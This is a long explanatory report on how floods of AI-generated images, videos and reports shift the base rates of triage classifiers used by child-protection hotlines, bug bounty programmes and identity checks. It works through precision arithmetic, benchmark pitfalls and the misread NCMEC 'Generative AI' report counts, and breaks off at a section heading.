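# Keeping AI triage classifiers reliable when synthetic inputs and base rates shift

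## What a triage classifier does and what synthetic input changes

A triage classifier scores every incoming item so that an organisation with more items than its reviewers can promptly check can decide which ones a person looks at first. Hotlines use them on reported images of child abuse, software companies on reports of security flaws, and identity checkers on the documents and selfies of people who apply for accounts online. Before relying on a classifier, its operator measures its error rates on items with known answers and uses those rates to estimate roughly how it will perform on the queue.

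Generative AI makes images, video and text of all these kinds cheap to produce, and much of the output enters the same intake as everything else. Whether or not a synthetic item is what the reviewers are looking for, such items make the intake less like the one on which the operator measured the error rates. An unchanged classifier can then start to fill the queue with false alarms or miss the items the operator bought it to catch.

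### From incoming item to outcome

Google offers other organisations a classifier for abusive images and videos, the Content Safety API, and its documentation describes a typical triage process. The organisation collects files from user reports, web crawlers or earlier filters and sends them to the service, which returns a priority value for each file. The organisation sorts its review queue by that value. A person must then review the files before the organisation may act on them.

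Most gates also have a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags an item. If the operator only sorts the queue, the threshold is in practice the score at which reviewers run out of time, and nobody sees the items below it.

Hotlines need scores because matching against known files no longer covers enough. Gioino (2026) explains in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) that a hash works like a fingerprint of an already identified file, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. Some matching tools tolerate cropping or re-encoding, but they still need a known original.

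Triage systems often run in series. The search-software company Elastic runs a "bug bounty" programme through the platform HackerOne, paying outsiders who report flaws in its products. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, HackerOne's AI screens each report first, and only the reports it passes reach Elastic's AI system, which analyses each one and then runs a separate review to challenge the analysis. A human makes the final decision. Because Elastic's system receives only filtered reports, the share of genuine flaws among them may differ from the share among all the reports submitted to HackerOne.

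The steps after the human decision vary. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its analysts label files by type of content and estimated age of the child, and its systems then recognise the same files when they arrive again. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* records that NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000, or about one in 400, that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

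A triage classifier can miss a target or raise a false alarm, and the two mistakes affect different people. A miss harms a child who gets no help, everyone who runs the flawed software, or the person in whose name a stranger now holds an account. A false alarm first takes up reviewers' time. A senior engineer at Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and most analyst time goes to reports that the company closes as informative or not applicable.

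If no reviewer catches a false alarm, it harms someone outside the organization. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that more than 500 people had contacted the broadcaster about losing their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and that many users said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaching its child abuse rules. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that one product in a US government test of remote identity checks let through only about half of the legitimate users.

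An operator who reviews only flagged items will learn a good deal about false alarms but almost nothing about misses, because missed items never enter the queue. Each kind of error also makes the other worse. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the British hotline the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), describes how investigators spend so much time telling synthetic material from photographs that they respond late to children in immediate danger.

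### The counts behind the terms

A target is an item the gate is meant to find, and every other item is a non-target. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 items, and careful reviewers then check all of them, flagged or not.

| | Targets | Non-targets | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
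| All items | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of targets among all items that reach the classifier, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of targets that the classifier flags, 80 in 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, 45 in 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, 80 in 125, or 0.64.

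Most confusion about these numbers comes from their denominators. The false positive rate in the table is 5%, yet 36% of the alerts are false, and both figures count the same 45 false alerts. The true and false positive rates each use one column of the table, while precision uses both, so precision depends on how many targets and non-targets arrive as well as on how well the classifier tells them apart.

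Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide when targets are rare. It is 93.5% in the table, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90%. Elastic reports that its own system's accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and its precision from 52% to 68%, over five rounds of tuning on a sample of 300 old reports. Reviewers notice the precision figure because it measures the share of reports recommended for acceptance that deserve it.

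Moving the threshold moves items between the two rows. A higher threshold might leave 60 targets and 15 non-targets flagged, which raises precision to 0.80 but doubles missed targets to 40. A classifier therefore has a separate pair of true positive and false positive rates for each threshold, and a vendor who quotes one pair has chosen the threshold it applies to.

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If 200 items receive a score of about 0.3 and about 60 of them turn out to be targets, the scores are calibrated at that point, and the operator can read 0.3 as a probability. Many classifiers promise less. The documentation from Google says that a higher priority means a greater likelihood of abusive material, which is a statement about order, and a score can order items perfectly without being a probability. (Engineers also say "calibrating" when they mean adjusting a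 system's rules against past cases, as Elastic does. That is a different activity.)

Identity-checking literature often counts a successful match as the "positive" result. The "false negative" in Nextgov's story is therefore a genuine person whom the system turned away, but that person is a false positive if the target is an impostor. The terms "false acceptance" (a miss) and "false rejection" (a false alarm) are less ambiguous. A US government test of seven systems for validating identity documents used them. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that a single vendor met the goal for false acceptance, a different one met the goal for false rejection, and none met both.

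### Gates for harm and gates for origin

All the gates described so far check for harm or validity, such as whether an image shows abuse, a reported flaw is real, or an applicant is an impostor. A growing number of organisations also run a gate for synthetic origin, which checks only whether AI made the item.

The two can sit side by side. Google's systems find and report suspected abuse material, and a further classifier, which the company announced in August 2026, tags the files in those reports that AI probably made, wholly or in part. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, presents the tag as context for investigators, without a final ruling on whether the harm is real-life or AI-generated. In 30 days the system tagged roughly 50,000 files, about 6% of those it analysed. That 6% is the share flagged, which is not the same as the share that is synthetic.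 (In the table above the classifier flags 12.5% of items while prevalence is 10%.)

Identity checkers also use origin gates. The US General Services Administration's *Identity Fraud Detection Playbook* (2025) describes an analyst who has to determine whether a submitted photograph or scanned passport was generated or manipulated. Software helps by supplying a finding such as "Likely Manipulated."

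An origin gate and a harm gate can correctly give opposite results for the same item. The State Department's *Uploading a Digital Photo*, a guide to renewing a US passport online, shows an applicant whose own photograph failed because the background was not plain white. The department also refuses a second picture, which an AI tool made from the first, even though it looks acceptable. A harm gate that screens for impostors should let this applicant through, but an origin gate that screens for synthetic photographs should stop the second picture.

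### Four kinds of item

Target and non-target are the harm gate's categories, and real and synthetic are the origin gate's. Crossing them gives four cells.

| | Child protection | Security reports | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | Photograph of a child being abused | Genuine flaw that a person found and described | Stolen passport in someone else's hands |
| Synthetic target | AI-made abuse image of a known victim | Genuine flaw in an AI-written report | Deepfake video of the person on a stolen driving licence |
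| Real non-target | Medical photograph | Mistaken report by a person | Genuine applicant with an ordinary photograph |
| Synthetic non-target | AI-made image that breaks no law | AI-written report of a flaw that does not exist | Genuine applicant with an AI-made portrait |

The passport and deepfake examples both come from the list of threats in NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on proving identity. The list has no separate category for AI because the guidelines address impersonation regardless of the tools used.

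A hotline that discarded synthetic files would discard cases with real victims. Offenders train image generators on pictures of children whom they or others abused years ago, and analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made material since 2023, and it tracks cases in which classmates use "nudify" apps on pictures of a child they know. UK law also bans making, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse imagery whether or not AI produced it, as IWF sets out.

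The same is true of security reports, though less is at stake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data transfer tool curl, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 almost every security report to the project used AI to some degree, and 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. A filter against AI-written reports would have removed nearly all of the genuine flaws. Using AI to some degree does not necessarily make a report synthetic, which means wholly or largely made by a generative model. A report that a person researched and a chatbot polished is a borderline case.

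The non-targets are just as mixed. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, points out in *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) that not all AI-made imagery is illegal abuse material, but analysts must still view and classify it. Not every worthless item is synthetic, either. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg put "AI slop" at about 20% of that year's submissions to curl and genuine vulnerabilities at about 5%, which leaves about three quarters in neither group. He calls a good part of the rest "human slop", but suspects that AI wrote much of that too.

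A non-target can still be useful. Curl received seven reports in one week of April 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* confirmed one as a vulnerability. Reports of this kind, mostly AI-assisted, tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Maintainers want to fix these problems, but the reports do not belong in an urgent security queue.

All of this depends on what the operator has decided to look for. When IWF discusses investigators, it counts resources diverted to synthetic cases as false positives, although it also treats this imagery as criminal and works to remove it. These positions are consistent because a gate for illegal material and a gate for children in immediate danger have different targets, and a synthetic image can be a target for the first but not the second. An operator who has not written down which gate it is running cannot measure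 any of the rates in the table of counts.

### What a flood can change

A flood of synthetic items can change the volume of the intake, the prevalence of targets in it, and what targets or non-targets look like.

A high volume of items is a burden even when the items are good. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in May 2026 as saying that more than one security report was arriving a day, double the 2025 rate, and that the reports were better and working hours longer than ever.

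Prevalence can rise or fall as AI use grows. Computer Weekly reported that more than 15% of submissions to curl used to be confirmed vulnerabilities, but that the rate fell below 5% in 2025. By the following spring, according to Stenberg, it had recovered to 15–16% while the number of submissions kept climbing.

The look of a class can change more than once. The IWF notes that early AI-made abuse images had an airbrushed finish and uniform lighting, while some from 2025 seem deliberately imperfect, as if to imitate amateur photographs. The number of AI-made abuse videos it identified also rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Statisticians call a change in prevalence alone "label shift" and a change in how targets or non-targets look "class-conditional shift".

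A hypothetical queue illustrates the size of these changes. It receives 1,000,000 items a month, of which 10,000 (1%) are targets. Its classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Then 4,000,000 synthetic non-targets a month begin to arrive in addition to the original intake, which is unchanged. The operator does not change the classifier or its threshold.

In version A, the classifier flags the synthetic items at the same rate as the old non-targets, 0.02. In version B, the synthetic items look more like targets, and the classifier flags them at 0.05. Volume and prevalence change by the same amount in both versions, so any difference between the two queues comes from how the new items look. The example is easier than most real intakes in that it adds no synthetic targets, so the true positive rate stays at 0.90.

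## Calculating how many alerts are true when targets are rare

Before the flood, the hypothetical classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 targets each month and 19,800 of the 990,000 non-targets. Reviewers receive 28,800 alerts, of which 31% are true. The synthetic items add only false alerts, so the number of true alerts stays at 9,000. In version A they add 80,000, so reviewers receive 108,800 alerts, of which 8.3% are true. In version B, where the classifier flags synthetic items more often, they add 200,000, so reviewers receive 228,800 alerts, of which 3.9% are true.

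### The formula in two forms

An operator can repeat this calculation for any queue from three rates:

> precision = (prevalence × true positive rate) / (prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Precision is the share of all items that are flagged targets, divided by the share of all items that are flagged. In version A, 10,000 of 5,000,000 items are targets, a prevalence of 0.002. Flagged targets make up 0.0018 of all items and flagged non-targets about 0.02, so precision is 8.3%.

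This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given a target into the probability of a target given an alert. The same rule is easier to use with odds, the number of targets for each non-target:

> odds that an alert is true = (true positive rate / false positive rate) × odds that an item is a target

The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which for the example's classifier is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. Before the flood there is one target for every 99 non-targets, so there are 45 true alerts for every 99 false ones. In version A there is one target for every 499 non-targets, so there are 45 true alerts for every 499 false ones. In version B the false positive rate over all non-targets rises to 0.044, which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 20. The flood therefore divides the odds that an alert is true by about five in both versions,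 and version B divides them by a further 2.2 because its items look more like targets.

A likelihood ratio of 45 is strong evidence about a single item, but an alert can still probably be false when targets are rare. People easily conclude from the ratio alone that an alert is probably true. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies this as the prosecutor's fallacy because it ignores how rare guilty people were among those searched. The formula gives a quick check: if prevalence is far below the false positive rate, most alerts are false, even if the classifier catches every target.

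### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In computer security, the argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both. If its false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, it also raises one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are true. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are true.

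The true positive rate matters much less. If the detector with the lower false positive rate catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that operators should judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect. In the test results Axelsson collected, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this scenario, though a few came close to the requirement.

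Axelsson assumed the two intrusions a day, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained real figures from the security team of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts in four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and about 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, and 49% matched real events with legitimate explanations. If the team counted any attempted attack as a target, the same alerts would have a precision of at least 27%.

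### Validating where targets are common

The formula is simple, but operators can seldom check it against a real queue because they don't know which alerts are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check it in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector searches the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on the US share index) for sudden moves and records each one as an economic announcement. Official calendars show whether there was an announcement at that time. Huang and colleagues ran the same detector on three pools of candidate times.

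| Pool | Candidates | Prevalence | Accepted | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 81.7% |

The detector's measured precision was 1.000 on the meeting dates, 0.910 on the first Fridays, and 0.183 in the remaining pool, where the formula gives 0.177. Someone who had validated it only on the first two pools might have expected their average, 0.955, in the third. Combining the three pools gives a false share of 59%, which doesn't describe any of them well.

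Huang and colleagues calculated the prediction of 0.177 using the true positive rate of the inflation pool itself, which an operator moving to a new queue would not know. Using the rate from the meeting dates, 0.90, makes little difference, since the formula then gives about 0.23, which is still far closer to the true value than 0.955.

The validation did not reveal that the detector had a false positive rate of 0.361. The detector was supposed to accept only moves of ten standard deviations, but its code compared a two-minute price move with the variation in a single second. Prices ordinarily move much further in two minutes than in one second, so about a third of uneventful periods passed the test. Huang and colleagues then simulated this detector alongside a correctly scaled one whose threshold of three standard deviations looked about as strict. At 2% prevalence, the faulty detector had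 a precision of 0.053 and the correctly scaled one had a precision of 0.882.

Measuring precision at high prevalence could not have exposed the fault. The pool of meeting dates contains only targets, so a detector would have had a precision of 1.000 there whatever its false positive rate. Precision still varies little with the false positive rate when a pool has only a few non-targets. At 95% prevalence, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 has a precision of 99.9% if its false positive rate is 0.02, and 97.9% if it is 0.361. At 1% prevalence, the corresponding precisions are 31% and 2.5%.

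Huang and colleagues describe high-prevalence validation as close to no evidence about performance at low prevalence. They are right about precision but overstate the case a little, because the same data can still reveal a high false positive rate. The first-Friday pool included 36 dates without an announcement, and the detector accepted 11 of them, or 31%. With so few dates, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 18% to 47%, but even 18% would have been a warning, which the precision of 0.910 obscured. An operator should therefore ask for the false positive rate and the number of non-targets used to calculate it.

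These data are financial events and the detector is a simple price threshold, so the shares of false alerts don't apply to child protection or identity checks. The same arithmetic applies in those settings, and a fault can stay hidden in the same way.

### What a higher threshold costs

An operator facing version A can raise the threshold to get rid of false alerts, but will also miss some targets. The operator can use signal detection theory to estimate how many targets will be missed.

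Signal detection theory starts from two distributions of scores, one for targets and one for non-targets. Targets tend to score higher, but the distributions overlap. The true positive rate is the share of targets that score above the threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that do.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, the operator can calculate it from one pair of error rates:

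> d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the example's classifier, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 3.3.

Lowering the criterion from the top of the scale to the bottom raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate from 0 to 1. Plotting the first rate against the second produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Under these assumptions, d′ determines the whole curve, and the criterion determines the operator's position on it.

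The distinction matters when a vendor advertises a better true positive rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that when people watch for rare signals, a change in how many they detect can come from a change in sensitivity or in criterion, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. The example's classifier could reach a true positive rate of 0.95 at the same d′ if its threshold were lowered, but its false positive rate would rise to 4.6% and its precision before the flood would fall from 31% to 17%.

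Some of the overlap is permanent. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows this for detectors of AI-written text. If a person and a model could both have produced the same passage, no algorithm can be certain which of them did. A better classifier can use evidence that a cruder one misses, but it is still limited to the evidence in the item.

To restore precision to 31%, the operator of version A again needs 45 true alerts for every 99 false ones. With one target for every 499 non-targets, the likelihood ratio must rise from 45 to about 227. If scores are normal with equal variance, the threshold must move from 2.05 to about 2.73 standard deviations above the average non-target. The false positive rate then falls from 2% to about 0.32%, and the true positive rate falls from 90% to about 73%. The gate now misses 2,700 targets a month instead of 1,000, even though the flood contained no targets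 and the targets look the same as before.

The 73% figure assumes that the two distributions are equally wide, which they may not be. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested airport security officers and found that the non-target distribution was only about half as wide as the target distribution. Earlier studies had put the ratio nearer 0.6. The widths probably differ because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which could well be true of abuse images or software flaws too. With a ratio of 0.6, the same calculation gives a true positive rate of about 82%.

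An operator with enough labelled scores can use the classifier's own ROC curve instead of the assumption. But the useful part of the curve is the far left, where false positive rates are very low and hard to estimate. At a rate of 0.32%, a test set with 1,000 non-targets would produce about three false alerts, and one more or one fewer would change the estimated rate by about a third.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

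Developers usually test classifiers on sets with a far higher share of targets than a real queue, often half, because targets are hard to collect. The scores they report from these tests either don't depend on prevalence or reflect the prevalence of the test set. Here are the usual scores for the example's classifier, all at the same threshold.

| | Balanced test set | Queue before the flood | Version A |
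|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.083 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target (0.99 here if the scores are normal with equal variance). It does not depend on prevalence. Accuracy rises slightly as targets become rarer and a larger share of alerts are false, because most of the added items are non-targets that the classifier correctly does not flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it changes with prevalence, but an F1 of 0.94 from a balanced test applies only when targets are as common as they were in that test.

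A comparison of two detectors of AI-made images shows how this can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble, which combines the scores of several detectors, and compared it with its best single member on 1,000 real faces and 1,000 synthetic ones, which were the targets. Each made 106 mistakes, for an accuracy of 94.7%. The ensemble missed 40 synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 66 real ones, while the single detector missed 99 and wrongly flagged 7. The ensemble therefore had a higher true positive rate and a slightly higher F1.

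Singh and colleagues calculated precision at 1% prevalence, which they consider plausible for a general stream of content. Precision was 0.565 for the single detector and 0.128 for the ensemble. In a set of 100,000 images, 1,000 of them synthetic, the ensemble would catch 59 more synthetic images than the single detector and raise about 5,800 more false alarms.

The reversal is real but narrower than it may sound. The single detector already had the higher AUC on the benchmark, 0.996 to 0.990, so only a buyer who went by F1 or the true positive rate would have chosen the ensemble. Both systems also ran at a threshold of 0.5, and a higher one would have removed some of the ensemble's false alarms. The 0.565 figure is based on seven wrongly flagged faces, and allowing for chance alone, the true value could be anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.76. Even the low end of that range is well above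 any plausible value for the ensemble.

A bigger problem is that the error rates may not hold elsewhere, and a prevalence correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Singh and colleagues found that the real and synthetic faces had different JPEG compression settings, so a detector could have told them apart from those settings alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, they could not distinguish any of the systems from guessing.

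Rare targets cause the same problem in medical imaging. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus, with one cancer image for every 100 others. The competition scored entries by their precision at the threshold that catches 90% of cancers. During development, one team's system had an AUC of 0.78, which sounds moderately useful, but its precision was 0.01, about the same as picking images at random. Another team reported 97% accuracy on its own validation images, where a system that flagged nothing would have scored about 95%. That team's precision at 90% recall was 8.9%.

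For rare targets, many engineers replace AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on prevalence. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is not generally an improvement. AUC counts all false positives equally, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores. AUPRC therefore suits a team that reads only the top of the queue, but not a hotline that worries about targets near the bottom, even when targets are rare.

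Optimising for AUPRC can also improve a classifier more on one part of the intake than on another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever change to the scores most improved AUPRC. This improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in their more realistic set-up it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. If an operator's user reports contain a higher proportion of targets than its web crawls, optimising for AUPRC could improve the classifier only on user reports.

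Thresholds chosen on a benchmark are also unsafe to rely on when prevalence changes. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) lowered prevalence from one in 100 to one in a million and looked for the threshold with the best F1. For a moderately strong classifier, that threshold rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99. A stronger classifier kept an AUC of at least 0.996 over the same range, so an operator watching only AUC would not have known that the threshold needed to move. The figure to ask a vendor for is the one the cancer competition used, which is precision at the true positive rate the gate needs, calculated for the prevalence in the operator's own queue.

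### When low precision is acceptable

At a precision of 8.3%, about one alert in twelve is true, and a hotline might gladly check twelve images to find one abused child. That is reasonable if reviewers can check every alert in time and stay accurate, and if the burden of a check is small compared with the harm of a miss. Any false alarms they fail to catch must also do little harm, unlike those that users blame for the loss of their Instagram accounts.

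Reviewer time usually runs out first. Suppose the reviewers in version A can still check only 28,800 alerts a month, the number they received before the flood. If they check the 108,800 alerts in order of arrival, they reach about a quarter of them and find about 2,400 targets. The gate as a whole then finds 24% of targets, although the threshold was lowered to preserve a true positive rate of 90%. If they instead check the 28,800 alerts with the highest scores, they find about 7,600 targets under the equal-variance assumption.

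The average of twelve looks per target also understates the work needed to find more targets by lowering the threshold. In version A, going from catching 73% of targets to catching 90% adds about 1,700 targets and 84,000 false alerts, or around fifty looks for each extra target. At two minutes a look, that is under two hours for a child who would otherwise have got no help, and few hotlines would refuse. At Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per security report, it is 25 to 50 hours for one more flaw. Choosing a threshold properly means working out this time per extra target along with the team's capacity.

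A gate that raises many false alerts can still miss many real targets. Yang and colleagues compared eleven successful attacks at a supercomputing centre with its alert logs and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the attacks.

Tolerance for false alarms may not last, either. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms when precision was low, even with enough time to check them all, though the only evidence at the time came from industrial plants such as power stations and paper mills. Operators also change which events raise an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a circumstance in which the rule no longer raises an alert. They added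 exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

Some exclusions are easy to exploit, though each may have been sensible when a maintainer wrote it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that depend on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable filename. Exclusions lasted as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique as they did on other rules. An operator who accepts low precision to avoid misses can therefore still have misses where nobody has gone back to check.

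## Finding out what is in the intake: child-abuse tips and security reports

To use the precision formula, an operator has to know how common targets are in the queue, but when a queue suddenly grows, they often know only the new total. The total may have risen because more targets or more non-targets arrived, one submitter widened a scan, a law changed, or the same items came in twice. NCMEC's CyberTipline and the curl project both had a sudden rise in AI-related reports, and in both cases the obvious interpretation was wrong or soon out of date.

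### What 485,000 "Generative AI" reports contained

The CyberTipline reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the last figure in July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper issued a correction a day later, explaining that the figure also covered attempts to create such images.

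The correction did not go nearly far enough. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and it told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of them concerned AI-generated material. The company scans public web data for known abuse images before training AI models on it, and had been reporting the matches. Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports with a ticked box involved no AI-made abuse image.

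Most of Amazon's matches were not abuse images of any kind. The company had chosen what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, so the scanner flagged many files that only resembled known images. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers had checked all 1,098,047 items it reported from these scans in 2025. They confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

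That is a precision of 0.4%, but the scanner's false positive rate was probably very low. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, or 0.05%, compared with 2% for the hypothetical classifier. Precision was low because the scan found only about two confirmed images per million items.

Amazon's photo storage service also matches uploads against known images, but a person verifies each match before the company reports it. The web scans produced 98% of the reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed in 2025, but only 17% of the ones they now count as confirmed. Monthly totals for each detection method would have made obvious this difference that a single total for "Amazon" would have hidden.

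### Who could have found out sooner

NCMEC complained that it could not use the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that without more detail her staff could not trace the material or get it removed, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon answered that, because of how it sourced the data, it did not have the information needed for an actionable report. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel.

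Amazon's later actions are hard to reconcile with its answer. Its reviewers rechecked more than a million items, and the company found web addresses for some of the confirmed images and sent those addresses to NCMEC. It evidently could recover much of the information missing from the original reports.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC designed the form, and its documentation defines the mark to mean that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. NCMEC had known since at least early 2025 that companies also used the mark for other things, such as a known image in training data, a text prompt asking for abuse material, or a user's attempt to upload a known image along with a prompt. A company could explain which it meant only in a free-text box. Amazon could have explained its reports in one short paragraph. Reports from its AI division rose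 from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000, and Pfefferkorn asks why that jump did not lead to a conversation that settled the matter.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems, but that companies decide what to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only that month. Better options on the reporting form for describing AI's role would not have revealed the false positives, because Amazon had not yet checked its matches. But if the form had required companies to say whether a person had looked at the file, NCMEC would at least have known that nobody had looked at these.

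Companies also failed to mark many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. A triage team that relied on the companies' marks would have overestimated the number of AI-related cases from Amazon and missed most of the AI-generated files from other companies.

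### Why the 2025 total fell from 1.5 million to 400,000

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, gives a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC's website later gave "more than 400,000" for the same year. NCMEC does not explain the change, but Amazon's retraction almost certainly accounts for it, since subtracting the retracted reports from 1.5 million leaves about 406,000.

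| Role of AI in the 2025 reports | March 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, nothing actionable | 1.1 million | not listed |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to generate it | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
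| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Unknown | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |

The "unknown" row grew by about 67,000. The March categories add up to about 1.43 million, which leaves about 70,000 reports uncategorized. NCMEC may have moved these into "unknown".

AI-related reports rose in 2025 even without the ones Amazon retracted. The remaining total is still about six times the 2024 total, and about 182,000 of the remaining reports concern users who possessed AI-made abuse material or used AI tools to make or alter such material. The size of the rise is uncertain because half the remaining reports have no known role for AI. The full-year breakdown does not fit well with the impression, after Bloomberg's story, that there had been no increase. McNulty had said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn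 inferred that reports of AI-generated abuse material were rare.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps a narrower count, of images that its analysts have viewed and judged illegal. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 4,512 AI-generated images in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026. The 40% in the title compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050.

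A misread checkbox cannot inflate a count like this, but analysts may find more AI-made images because they spend more time looking for them. The count is therefore good evidence that the material exists, but not of how common it is. Children's own requests for help depend less on where analysts look. In 2026 a British removal service received 420 reports from children about explicit images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered. That was already more than the 397 received in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

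### How Meta's procedures changed the police queue

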